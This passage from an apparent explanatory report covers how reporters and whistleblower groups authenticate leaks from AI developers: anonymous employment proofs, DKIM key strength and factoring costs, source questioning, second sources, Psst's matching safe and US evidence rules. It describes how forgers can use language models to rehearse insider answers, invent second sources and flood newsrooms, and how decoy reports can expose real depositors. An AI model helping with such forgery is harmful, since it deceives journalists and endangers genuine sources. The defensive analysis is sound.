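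The second tool relies on LinkedIn, which lets members verify a work email address. A browser extension records the LinkedIn page that shows the verified address, then uses a program called TLSNotary to prove that LinkedIn sent this information without revealing the source's name. Former employees can also use the tool if they verified the address before they left. Someone other than the source has to vouch for the recording, because a source who controlled the whole process could invent the page.

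With the third tool, the source connects to Psst from the office. Large companies such as Apple and Google have well-known blocks of internet addresses, so a server can detect that a visitor is on their network. The tool routes the request through a content delivery network, a service that relays traffic for many websites, so the employer's network records a visit to an ordinary website. Psst then gives the source a signed token showing that someone was recently inside that company's network.

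The disguise would fail if monitoring software on a work laptop recorded what the source was doing. A visitor using the office network might also pass the check. Psst found that outsiders seldom posed as insiders in the settings it studied, and it expects lawyers and journalists to catch false reports later. The network check is therefore a reasonable first filter, but weak evidence for a reporter to rely on when publishing.

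| Method | What it proves | What the employer could see | Who must be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring signature | One of the listed people signed this message | The list of names, if someone publishes the signature | Whoever confirms that the keys belong to employees |
| ZK Email | Someone has a signed company email of a stated kind | Its own copy of the email, and perhaps a record of the download | The company's mail server, the source of the public key and, in one version, whoever set up the proof system |
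| StealthNote | Someone signed in to a company account to post this message | Possibly a record of the sign-in | Google and the company's account administrators |
| Grocery list | Someone sent a new email from a company address | A shopping list going to a personal address | The company's mail server and the server that checks the list |
| LinkedIn and TLSNotary | LinkedIn verified a work address for this member | Nothing new, if the source uses their own device and network | LinkedIn and whoever vouches for the recording |
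| Company network | Someone recently connected from inside the network | A visit to an ordinary website | Psst and the content delivery network |

Several of these tools are prototypes. Nobody appears to have published a case in which one of them authenticated a leak about an AI developer.

### How a document can undo an anonymous proof

If a source proves only that they work at an AI developer with 3,000 employees, an employer with no other information would give each employee a 1 in 3,000 chance of being the source. But if the source also sends a reporter a memo that only 12 people could open, the employer can check who had access once the memo appears in the news. Each of those 12 people then has a 1 in 12 chance. The anonymity set has shrunk from 3,000 people to 12, although nobody has broken the cryptography.

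Even 1 in 12 may be too optimistic. If one of the 12 had already complained about the project, managers might consider her five times as likely to be the source as each of the others. Her share of the suspicion would then be 5 / (5 + 11) = 31%. A second leak could narrow the list of suspects further. Suppose that 40 people could open the second memo and only three of them could also open the first. If the employer assumes that both leaks came from the same person, it has three suspects.

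The proof of employment does not show the reporter that the source is one of the 12 people with access to the memo. Any of the other 2,988 employees could have passed the same check and forged the memo. A ring signature naming only the 12 would be much better evidence of access. Once the memo was public, the employer would learn little from this smaller ring that it could not learn from its own access records, except that the source was not someone else who had found a copy. If the reporter planned to publish the claim but not the memo, revealing the smaller ring would be a serious mistake.

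A source can sometimes choose safer material to leak. If a summary of the memo went to 400 people and included the important fact, a leak based on the summary would leave 400 suspects. The reporter would get less detail but could publish more of what they received.

### What a proof of employment leaves open

A real employee can lie, exaggerate or misunderstand. A company of 3,000 includes recruiters, accountants and office managers who could all pass a check based on a company email address, though most of them may never have seen a safety test. An employee with a grudge might be more dangerous than an outside forger because they know the project names and how their colleagues write.

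Someone who steals an employee's password can use the account to sign in to StealthNote or send a signed email. An employee can also do either for a friend or for money. Anonymity makes this harder to discourage because nobody can tell which employee lent the account. Asking for a new proof with each important message would at least show that the person still had access to the account.

The company can also create false insiders. Because it controls its mail server, it could open accounts for employees who do not exist and produce valid proofs for them. A company could do this to embarrass a newsroom or find out which reporters were talking to its staff, though there is no known case of an AI developer doing so.

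### How strong are the keys?

All these email checks work only if nobody else can work out the company's private key. In 2012 a security researcher, Zachary Harris, noticed that Google signed its email with a 512-bit key. According to Green, Harris showed that someone could break such a key within hours on rented computers, and he used the weakness to forge emails from Google's founders. Google and other companies then moved to keys of 1,024 or 2,048 bits.

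Many domains still have short keys. heise's *Emails* describes a mid-2024 survey in which researchers examined a million of the most popular domains and found DKIM keys for about 475,000. Almost half the keys had 1,024 bits or fewer. The researchers also broke a 512-bit key for about €8 and used it to send a forged email with a valid signature.

DKIM rules still allow 1,024-bit keys. CERT/CC notes that the standard requires at least that length for keys in long-term use, and SIDN's *Outdated DKIM keys are easy to crack* cites a later rule that sets the same minimum for accepting a signature. By contrast, McPherrin (2026) writes in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* that the system for securing websites abandoned 1,024-bit RSA more than a decade ago.

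Breaking these keys became more realistic on 19 September 2026, when Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit number from a public challenge. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two primes, so anyone can multiply them to check the result. The work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). A GPU-year is the work one graphics processor does in a year.

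The standard formula for the fastest known factoring method suggests that a 1,024-bit number needs roughly 30 times as much work, or about 900 GPU-years. That would take five weeks on 10,000 GPUs and cost about $16 million, assuming a price of $2 per GPU-hour. Most individuals could not afford this, but a government or a large technology company could. Even before Weis's result, McPherrin thought a government or another organisation with many computers might be able to factor a 1,024-bit key.

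The cost may already be lower. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that DeepMind's agents had found cheaper ways both to forge 1,024-bit signatures and to factor the keys. Some forgery results do not apply to email, however. *New Attack Against RSA* (Schneier, 2026) discusses one that took 1,380 years of processor time and works only on signatures without padding, the fixed formatting that most systems, including DKIM, add before signing.

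A 2,048-bit key is far safer. By the same formula, breaking one would take about 35 billion times as much work as breaking RSA-896, and Ivezic considers such keys still out of reach for conventional computers (*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, 2026). The first thing to check about a leaked email with a valid signature is therefore the key's length, which anyone can look up while the key remains in DNS. A valid signature from a 2,048-bit key is still strong evidence. A signature from a 1,024-bit key is good evidence that an ordinary hoaxer didn't fake the email, but weaker evidence if a government might want to.

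Old emails are a particular problem because replacing a key does not strengthen signatures already made with the old one. Someone who broke a company's 1,024-bit key from 2019 could forge emails dated to that year. This would resemble Green's plan to publish old keys, except that only the attacker would have the key and everyone else might continue to trust it. A company could also cite the possibility of forgery to deny a real email.

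### The joint statement on cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and are not an immediate threat to the public (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses do not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to these standards by mid-2027. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026), CyberScoop interpreted the announcement as a strong sign that no sudden collapse was coming.

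The statement does not name the affected systems, so it gives no specific reason to reject a DKIM signature today, but it does give a reason to record evidence early. Almost all DKIM keys use RSA, Google's login tokens also depend on a digital signature, and many zero-knowledge proofs rely on elliptic curves, another older kind of cryptography. If one of these later proved weak, new standards would protect new messages but not repair old signatures. A reporter who had an important email time-stamped now, using a method that did not depend on the same mathematics, could still show that the email existed before the weakness became public.

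### Whether to demand signed material

A newsroom that receives many fabricated leaks might consider only those with a valid company signature or proof of employment. This would take little work, since the check can be automated and requires no knowledge of AI. It would stop nearly all the forgers described so far, who made badges, screenshots and memos but had no access to a company's keys or accounts. An editor's eagerness for a scoop would not affect the result.

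The rule would also reject most honest sources. An engineer may have only a chat message or a photograph of a dashboard. Contractors may not have a company email address, and people who were fired may have lost access before they decided to talk. For others, the signed email is the most dangerous thing to hand over, because the employer can look up who received it. A company that knew about the rule could also keep sensitive discussions out of email.

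The size of this loss depends on how many genuine sources can provide a proof. In the earlier example, a newsroom receives 1,000 tips, of which 200 are genuine. Suppose that 10% of the genuine tips come with a valid proof, and that 0.5% of the fabricated ones do because someone lied, or stole or borrowed an account. If the newsroom accepted only tips with a valid proof, it would accept 20 genuine tips and 4 fabricated ones, so 83% of the accepted tips would be genuine, but it would reject the other 180 genuine tips.

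Under the same assumptions, the lack of a proof lowers the chance that a tip is genuine only slightly, from 20% to about 18%. Reviewing signed tips first would therefore provide most of the benefit. Rejecting unsigned tips would mean discarding nine in ten genuine leaks on weak evidence.

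## Questioning sources, finding second sources and handling floods of tips

Many genuine insiders can't supply a signed email or proof of employment, so reporters still have to check unsigned leaks by older methods. They question the source, show the material to an expert, look for a second source and ask the company for comment. Newton wrote in Platformer that he took some comfort in knowing that rules he learned in journalism school, such as "Always get a second source", still expose hoaxes, though following them takes time and effort. A capable language model can help a forger prepare for all of these checks, especially when the forger can predict what the reporter will ask and whom the reporter will call.

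### Questions for the source

A good test question has an answer that employees know, that outsiders can't look up and that the reporter can verify. A source's claim that launch reviews happen on Thursdays is weak evidence of inside knowledge until the reporter can compare it with what a known employee has said. Reporters who have covered a company for years have many confirmed but unpublished details to check answers against, while someone who has just received a first tip about the company may have none.

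A forger can give a language model the company's papers, job advertisements and staff interviews and have it suggest answers to a reporter's questions within seconds. A pause of a minute is normal in a text chat, so the reporter would not notice the delay.

Suppose a reporter asks five questions and passes anyone who gets at least four right. If a real insider has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly and a forger has a 30% chance, 74% of insiders pass but only 3% of forgers do, so passing has a likelihood ratio of about 24. If using a model for research raises the forger's chance on each question to 60%, 34% of forgers pass and the ratio falls to about 2.2.

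The best questions are therefore about things that nobody wrote down, such as what went wrong at the last staff party. A reporter can also put a deliberate mistake in a question, for instance by asking what the "model release board" decided when the company has no such board. Most employees would correct the mistake, while a forger who is improvising may play along. But a trick question works best once, since a forger may be talking to other reporters too. The delivery-app hoaxer was talking to several newsrooms at once and could have used one reporter's questions to prepare for the next.

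A journalist's questions can also expose an honest source. If a source at a company of 3,000 reveals five details about themselves, each true of half the staff and unrelated to the others, only about 94 people fit all five. Trapp notes that a court might later force a journalist to name a source, so it is safer for the journalist to learn just enough to trust the source. Asking how the company approves a launch is better than asking who sat next to the source when it approved one, because hundreds of people may know the approval process.

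### Internal language and expert readers

Employees also know things that published papers rarely record, such as what people call a project in conversation, who has to approve an experiment and what happens when someone fills in a form wrongly. A reporter can ask the source how a leaked memo would normally have reached them, then ask a former employee whether that route makes sense.

A forger can have a model imitate the company's engineering blog or internal emails that courts have made public. But companies write blog posts for outsiders, and the emails may be several years old, so the forger may use a project name that staff have dropped. Real insiders make such mistakes too, especially contractors and people who have just joined. A wrong term should count heavily against someone who claims to have spent five years on the team, but hardly at all against a contractor who worked there for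 a month.

Expert readers have become a less reliable safeguard because a forger can now ask a model to read a memo as a sceptical engineer, list everything implausible and correct it before the memo is sent. This would probably have removed much of the meaningless mathematics from the fake Uber paper, and perhaps the long passage on regulators.

The model can't check the memo against facts that neither it nor the forger has. The most useful expert is therefore someone who recently did the same job at the same company, or who has independent information about the project. An engineer who knows how many processors the company had in March can tell whether the training run in the memo was possible. A general expert in machine learning may only be able to say that the memo is plausible, and a careful forger will already have made sure of that.

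### A second source

A second source is valuable only if they know the story independently of the first. Suppose a tip has a 20% chance of being genuine, and the first source's answers are four times as likely if it is genuine as if it isn't. Those answers raise the chance to 50%. A second, independent source whose account is equally strong evidence would raise it to 80%, but someone who heard the story from the first source would leave it at about 50%.

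Reporters can easily mistake repetition for confirmation. Two employees may sincerely say that managers overruled the safety team because they heard it from the same colleague. Reporters should ask each person how they know and trace the claim back to someone who was present or saw a record. They should also begin with an open question, such as how the company decided to launch the model, because asking whether managers overruled the safety team gives the second person the story they are supposed to confirm.

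A forger can invent a second source as easily as the first. A language model can give each source a different writing style, a slightly different memory of events and a mild dislike of the other. The small differences between their accounts might make the story more convincing.

A reporter can defeat most of this preparation by choosing the second source independently. If the reporter picks a name from the company's published papers and contacts that person through an address found elsewhere, the person who replies will almost certainly be someone the forger does not control. The main exception is a hijacked account. A former employee is often the safest person to try because they have no job to lose, though they may know little about recent events.

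Approaching a current employee carries more risk. The employee might tell the company, which would then know that someone had talked and roughly what about. A real source may also have no colleague they can safely recommend, so the delivery-app hoaxer's failure to suggest one was only weak evidence of a hoax.

### Asking the company for comment

The company can sometimes confirm or refute a leak, but a careless request for comment may reveal the source. If a reporter sends the company a leaked memo or quotes a sentence from it, the company can check who opened the file or, if it gave each recipient a slightly different version, match the wording to one person. In a safer request, the reporter describes the claim in their own words, leaves out dates and figures that appear only in the memo, and includes questions about matters they learned of elsewhere.

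However, a vague request usually gets a vague reply. If a reporter asks OpenAI whether it takes pre-launch safety tests seriously, it will say yes. A specific question gets a more useful answer, as with the Uber Eats badge. A reporter with a suspicious memo can ask whether the team named on it exists, provided enough people know the name to contradict a false answer.

A forger can't use a language model to make a nonexistent team real, so their best preparation is to use only names that are already public. They can also hope that the company refuses to comment, because some readers treat a refusal as confirmation, although it should change the odds that the leak is genuine very little. A company's request that the reporter withhold one particular detail for security reasons is much stronger evidence.

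### What Psst asks of insiders

An insider may prefer to approach a support organisation before a newsroom. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) keeps a guide to such organisations for people who work in AI. In it, AIWI says that Psst, the nonprofit behind the proofs of employment described earlier, takes cases of clear or possible lawbreaking or significant public interest, mainly in technology and government. AIWI advises people to contact Psst as early as possible.

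Psst offers legal help and runs an encrypted "safe" where employees can describe a concern. According to Psst, they can send the description to its lawyers immediately, keep it sealed until someone else deposits something related, or store it privately with a date stamp.

Psst's safe does not accept document dumps, which spares Psst from authenticating thousands of pages. But the main evidence is then the depositor's written account, and a language model can easily write a convincing one. Manifund's *Re-inventing Whistleblowing as Collective Action*, a funding appeal for the project, lists authentication among the safe's "known challenges" and says that the work with Harvard was meant to improve verification and reduce spam.

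A date stamp can help show that a second source is independent. If two employees deposited similar accounts in May and the story first appeared in the press in June, neither copied it from the press, though they might have talked to each other. A forger could also deposit ten different accusations and later produce only the one that matched the news, so a lawyer would need to know about every deposit the person had made.

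Psst's lawyers match reports by hand. Depositors can label a report with the organisation, department and type of concern, and the lawyers look for reports with similar labels. Psst says a lawyer then decrypts the reports to confirm the match and contacts each depositor separately. It plans to replace this with an automatic system, so that no person has to handle the reports before a match.

### How the Rendezvous Protocol works

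Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab built a prototype of such a system, called the Rendezvous Protocol. It addresses a common fear among employees, which is that whoever speaks first will be alone. Trapp says that more than 70% of whistleblower complaints end in dismissal or withdrawal without action, and that people can easily ignore or discredit a lone voice. Under the protocol, nobody reads a report until enough others about the same matter have arrived:

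1. The source's device encrypts the report so that only the chosen recipient, such as Psst or a journalist, can read it.
2. The device splits the encrypted report into fragments and sends them to servers that different organisations run.
3. The source attaches a proof of employment and labels the report with a company and an issue. The Applied Social Media Lab gives "fraud" and "AI safety" as examples of issues.
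4. When the number of reports with the same company and issue reaches a threshold that the recipient has set, each server sends its fragments to the recipient.
5. The recipient's device combines the fragments and decrypts the reports.

The protocol borrows from secret sharing. Suppose the secret is 7. The device picks another number at random, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. It gives one server the line's value at x = 1, which is 10, a second server the value at x = 2, which is 13, and a third the value at x = 3, which is 16. Any two servers can draw the line through their points and read its value at x = 0, which is 7. One server alone can't, because a line through a single point can have any value at x = 0. Real schemes use much larger numbers and keep only remainders after division, so that one server's value reveals nothing about the secret.

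The recipient therefore needs fragments from only some of the servers, so a single server that breaks down or withholds its fragment can't block a release. If a server supplies a forged fragment, the recipient can identify it. Even if enough servers combined their fragments early, they would obtain only the encrypted report, which they couldn't read without the recipient's key.

### How false insiders could abuse the matching

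These protections deal with dishonest servers, but they don't stop a dishonest depositor who follows every rule. With a threshold of two, anyone who can pass the employment check can release a real report by depositing a single false one with the right labels.

The recipient, not the forger, would receive the real report, but a lawyer or reporter might treat its match with the forged one as corroboration. A worried engineer might then agree to speak publicly because she believes a colleague has independently reported the same thing. If the colleague turns out to be invented, she is speaking alone, and the company can use the fake report to discredit hers.

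An employer could also use decoys to find out which issues its employees have reported, by filing a false report under each one. If Psst's lawyers contacted one of the false depositors about a match, the employer would learn that a real employee had probably complained about that issue. Psst promises never to tell one depositor who another is or what they wrote, but telling a depositor about a match reveals that another report exists. Decoys that named a department could narrow the search further.

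Proof of employment offers little protection here, because an employer can ask a loyal manager to file the report or invent an employee. It also may not stop one person from filing several reports. For example, two tokens from Psst's network check could come from the same person. A code that linked repeated reports from the same email address would help, but it would pose the same risk to anonymity as in ZK Email.

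Raising the threshold would hurt honest employees more than a determined employer. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) reported that 55 employees had used a test version of the safe in Psst's first year. If each had made one report, and the reports fell at random across ten companies and five issues (50 combinations), about 66% of reports would have enough matches with a threshold of two, but only about 2% would with a threshold of five. Real complaints tend to cluster around real problems, so the true figures would be higher, but an employer could still create four decoys much faster than four frightened engineers could decide to come forward.

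Psst has found that outsiders seldom pose as insiders. That offers little reassurance about a wealthy AI developer trying to find a leaker, because its decoys would be real insiders. Human review is still the best defence. A lawyer could question both depositors before telling either about a match, and treat the match as a reason to start checking rather than as a second source.

### When there are too many tips

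These checks take hours, while a language model can write a tip in seconds. A flood of fake tips can therefore hide real leaks even if reporters believe none of the fakes.

A newsroom that can examine ten tips a week can examine everything if it receives five genuine tips and five fakes. If the number of fakes rises to 45, it can examine only ten of the 50 tips. If it picks at random, each genuine tip's chance of being read falls from 100% to 20%.

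| Fake tips a week | All tips a week | Chance that a genuine tip is read | Genuine tips read a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 100% | 5 |
| 15 | 20 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 45 | 50 | 20% | 1 |
| 95 | 100 | 10% | 0.5 |

A small organisation could reach the lower rows quickly. According to GIJN, Psst received roughly 100 requests for support in its first year, or about two a week, and one person with a chatbot could send 100 in an afternoon.

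Alexios Mantzarlis told Platformer that Russian influence operations already use distraction as a tactic. He pointed to Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that sends fabricated material to newsrooms and fact-checkers and asks them to investigate it. Investigating it takes time whatever the verdict, and publishing the verdict shows the fake to readers who had never seen it. Ignoring the material is also risky, because some of it may be spreading elsewhere.

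People can flood a newsroom with tips without meaning any harm. In *ChatGPT Keeps Telling People 404 Media Can Solve Their Tech Support Problems* (October 2026), Koebler described dozens of plainly AI-written tips that the technology news site 404 Media had received over a few months. When its reporters asked the senders how they had found the site, all of them said a chatbot had recommended it. In many cases the chatbot had also written the email.

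Most of the senders seem to have been real people with real but minor problems. An Italian painter who had lost his Meta accounts attached a "nine-screenshot evidence dossier". Someone with poor phone reception asked 404 Media, the Washington Post and other news organisations for an independent investigation. A man whose ChatGPT assistant was unreliable sent a press release and a "verified evidence appendix" with an email the assistant had written. A well-organised file of evidence may now show only that the sender asked a chatbot for help.

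Dozens of tips over a few months are only a nuisance. Koebler says some of them are of legitimate public concern, so 404 Media would lose real stories if it discarded everything that AI had written. It would also ignore any insider who uses a chatbot to hide their writing style.

Sorting the queue would work better than discarding part of it. Suppose the newsroom with 45 fakes does a quick first check that correctly classifies 80% of genuine tips and 80% of fakes. Four genuine tips and nine fakes pass, and the reporters examine ten of these 13. The chance that they read any given genuine tip rises from 20% to about 62%. A check that is far too weak to justify publishing a story can still help reporters decide what to read first. The newsroom could put tips with specific, checkable claims near the top and occasionally sample the rest, in case forgers learn which tips pass the first check.

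### Reporting to regulators

Regulators also face floods of tips and forgeries, but they have powers that newsrooms lack. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models, opened an online reporting channel in November 2025. People can submit reports and answer follow-up questions anonymously, so officials can test a source much as a reporter would.

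The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from developers. Officials can therefore use an anonymous memo to decide which test or meeting to ask about, then compare the memo with the company's own records. The memo doesn't have to prove a breach by itself. A forged memo could still waste officials' and the company's time, and a vague tip might not give officials enough reason to start.

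### How US courts authenticate disputed evidence

A leak may also become evidence in a lawsuit. Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence sets a fairly low standard for authentication: whoever offers an item needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what they say it is. Testimony from a colleague who saw the same message on her own screen might be enough. An anonymous source could not testify without being identified, but lawyers can use a leaked document to work out which originals to demand from the company.

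Companies cannot easily keep evidence out of court by calling it a deepfake. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, published a survey of 931 judges in March 2026. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* reports that most federal courts would reject an unsupported deepfake objection. Iowa's Supreme Court took a similar view of a disputed video, according to an October 2026 post on Internet Cases. These courts offer some protection against the liar's dividend, at least during a trial.

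Federal judges have also drafted a special rule for deepfakes, Rule 901(c). A party objecting to an item would first have to offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that generative AI had fabricated it. The other side would then have to convince the judge that the item was more likely genuine than not. The law firm Baker Botts explains that this is a higher standard than the existing one.

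The draft could make leaked screenshots harder to use. To challenge one, a company might produce an export of its chat records that lacks the message, or an expert whose software labelled the screenshot fake. It is unclear whether a single detector's result would trigger the higher standard. If so, genuine photographs of computer screens would be especially vulnerable. The standard would also depend on how someone forged the item. A memo typed in a word processor would face only the ordinary standard, even if it was as false as one made by an AI model.

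The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) describes Rule 901(c) as prepared but not approved. UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* explains that the committee wanted a text it could adopt quickly if deepfakes became a problem. In May the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, recommended several other changes for approval or public comment, but not this one (Furman, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026). Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, thinks no new rule is necessary. She argued in 2020 that courts already had the tools to deal with deepfakes, and Starling Lab (2026) reports that she still holds this view.

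The committee planned a symposium for October 2026 to discuss whether courts need the rule at all. That month OpenAI and Meta warned that AI deepfakes could cause problems for US courts, and OpenAI said courts might have no reliable way to spot them, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). The warning is consistent with detectors' poor results on documents and compressed recordings. Both companies have an interest in the answer because they make generative AI and may face leaked evidence as defendants.

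Only 15 of the 931 judges in the survey, or 1.6%, had seen evidence challenged as a deepfake. This supports the committee's decision to wait. But the survey counted only objections, so it doesn't measure how many fakes went unnoticed.
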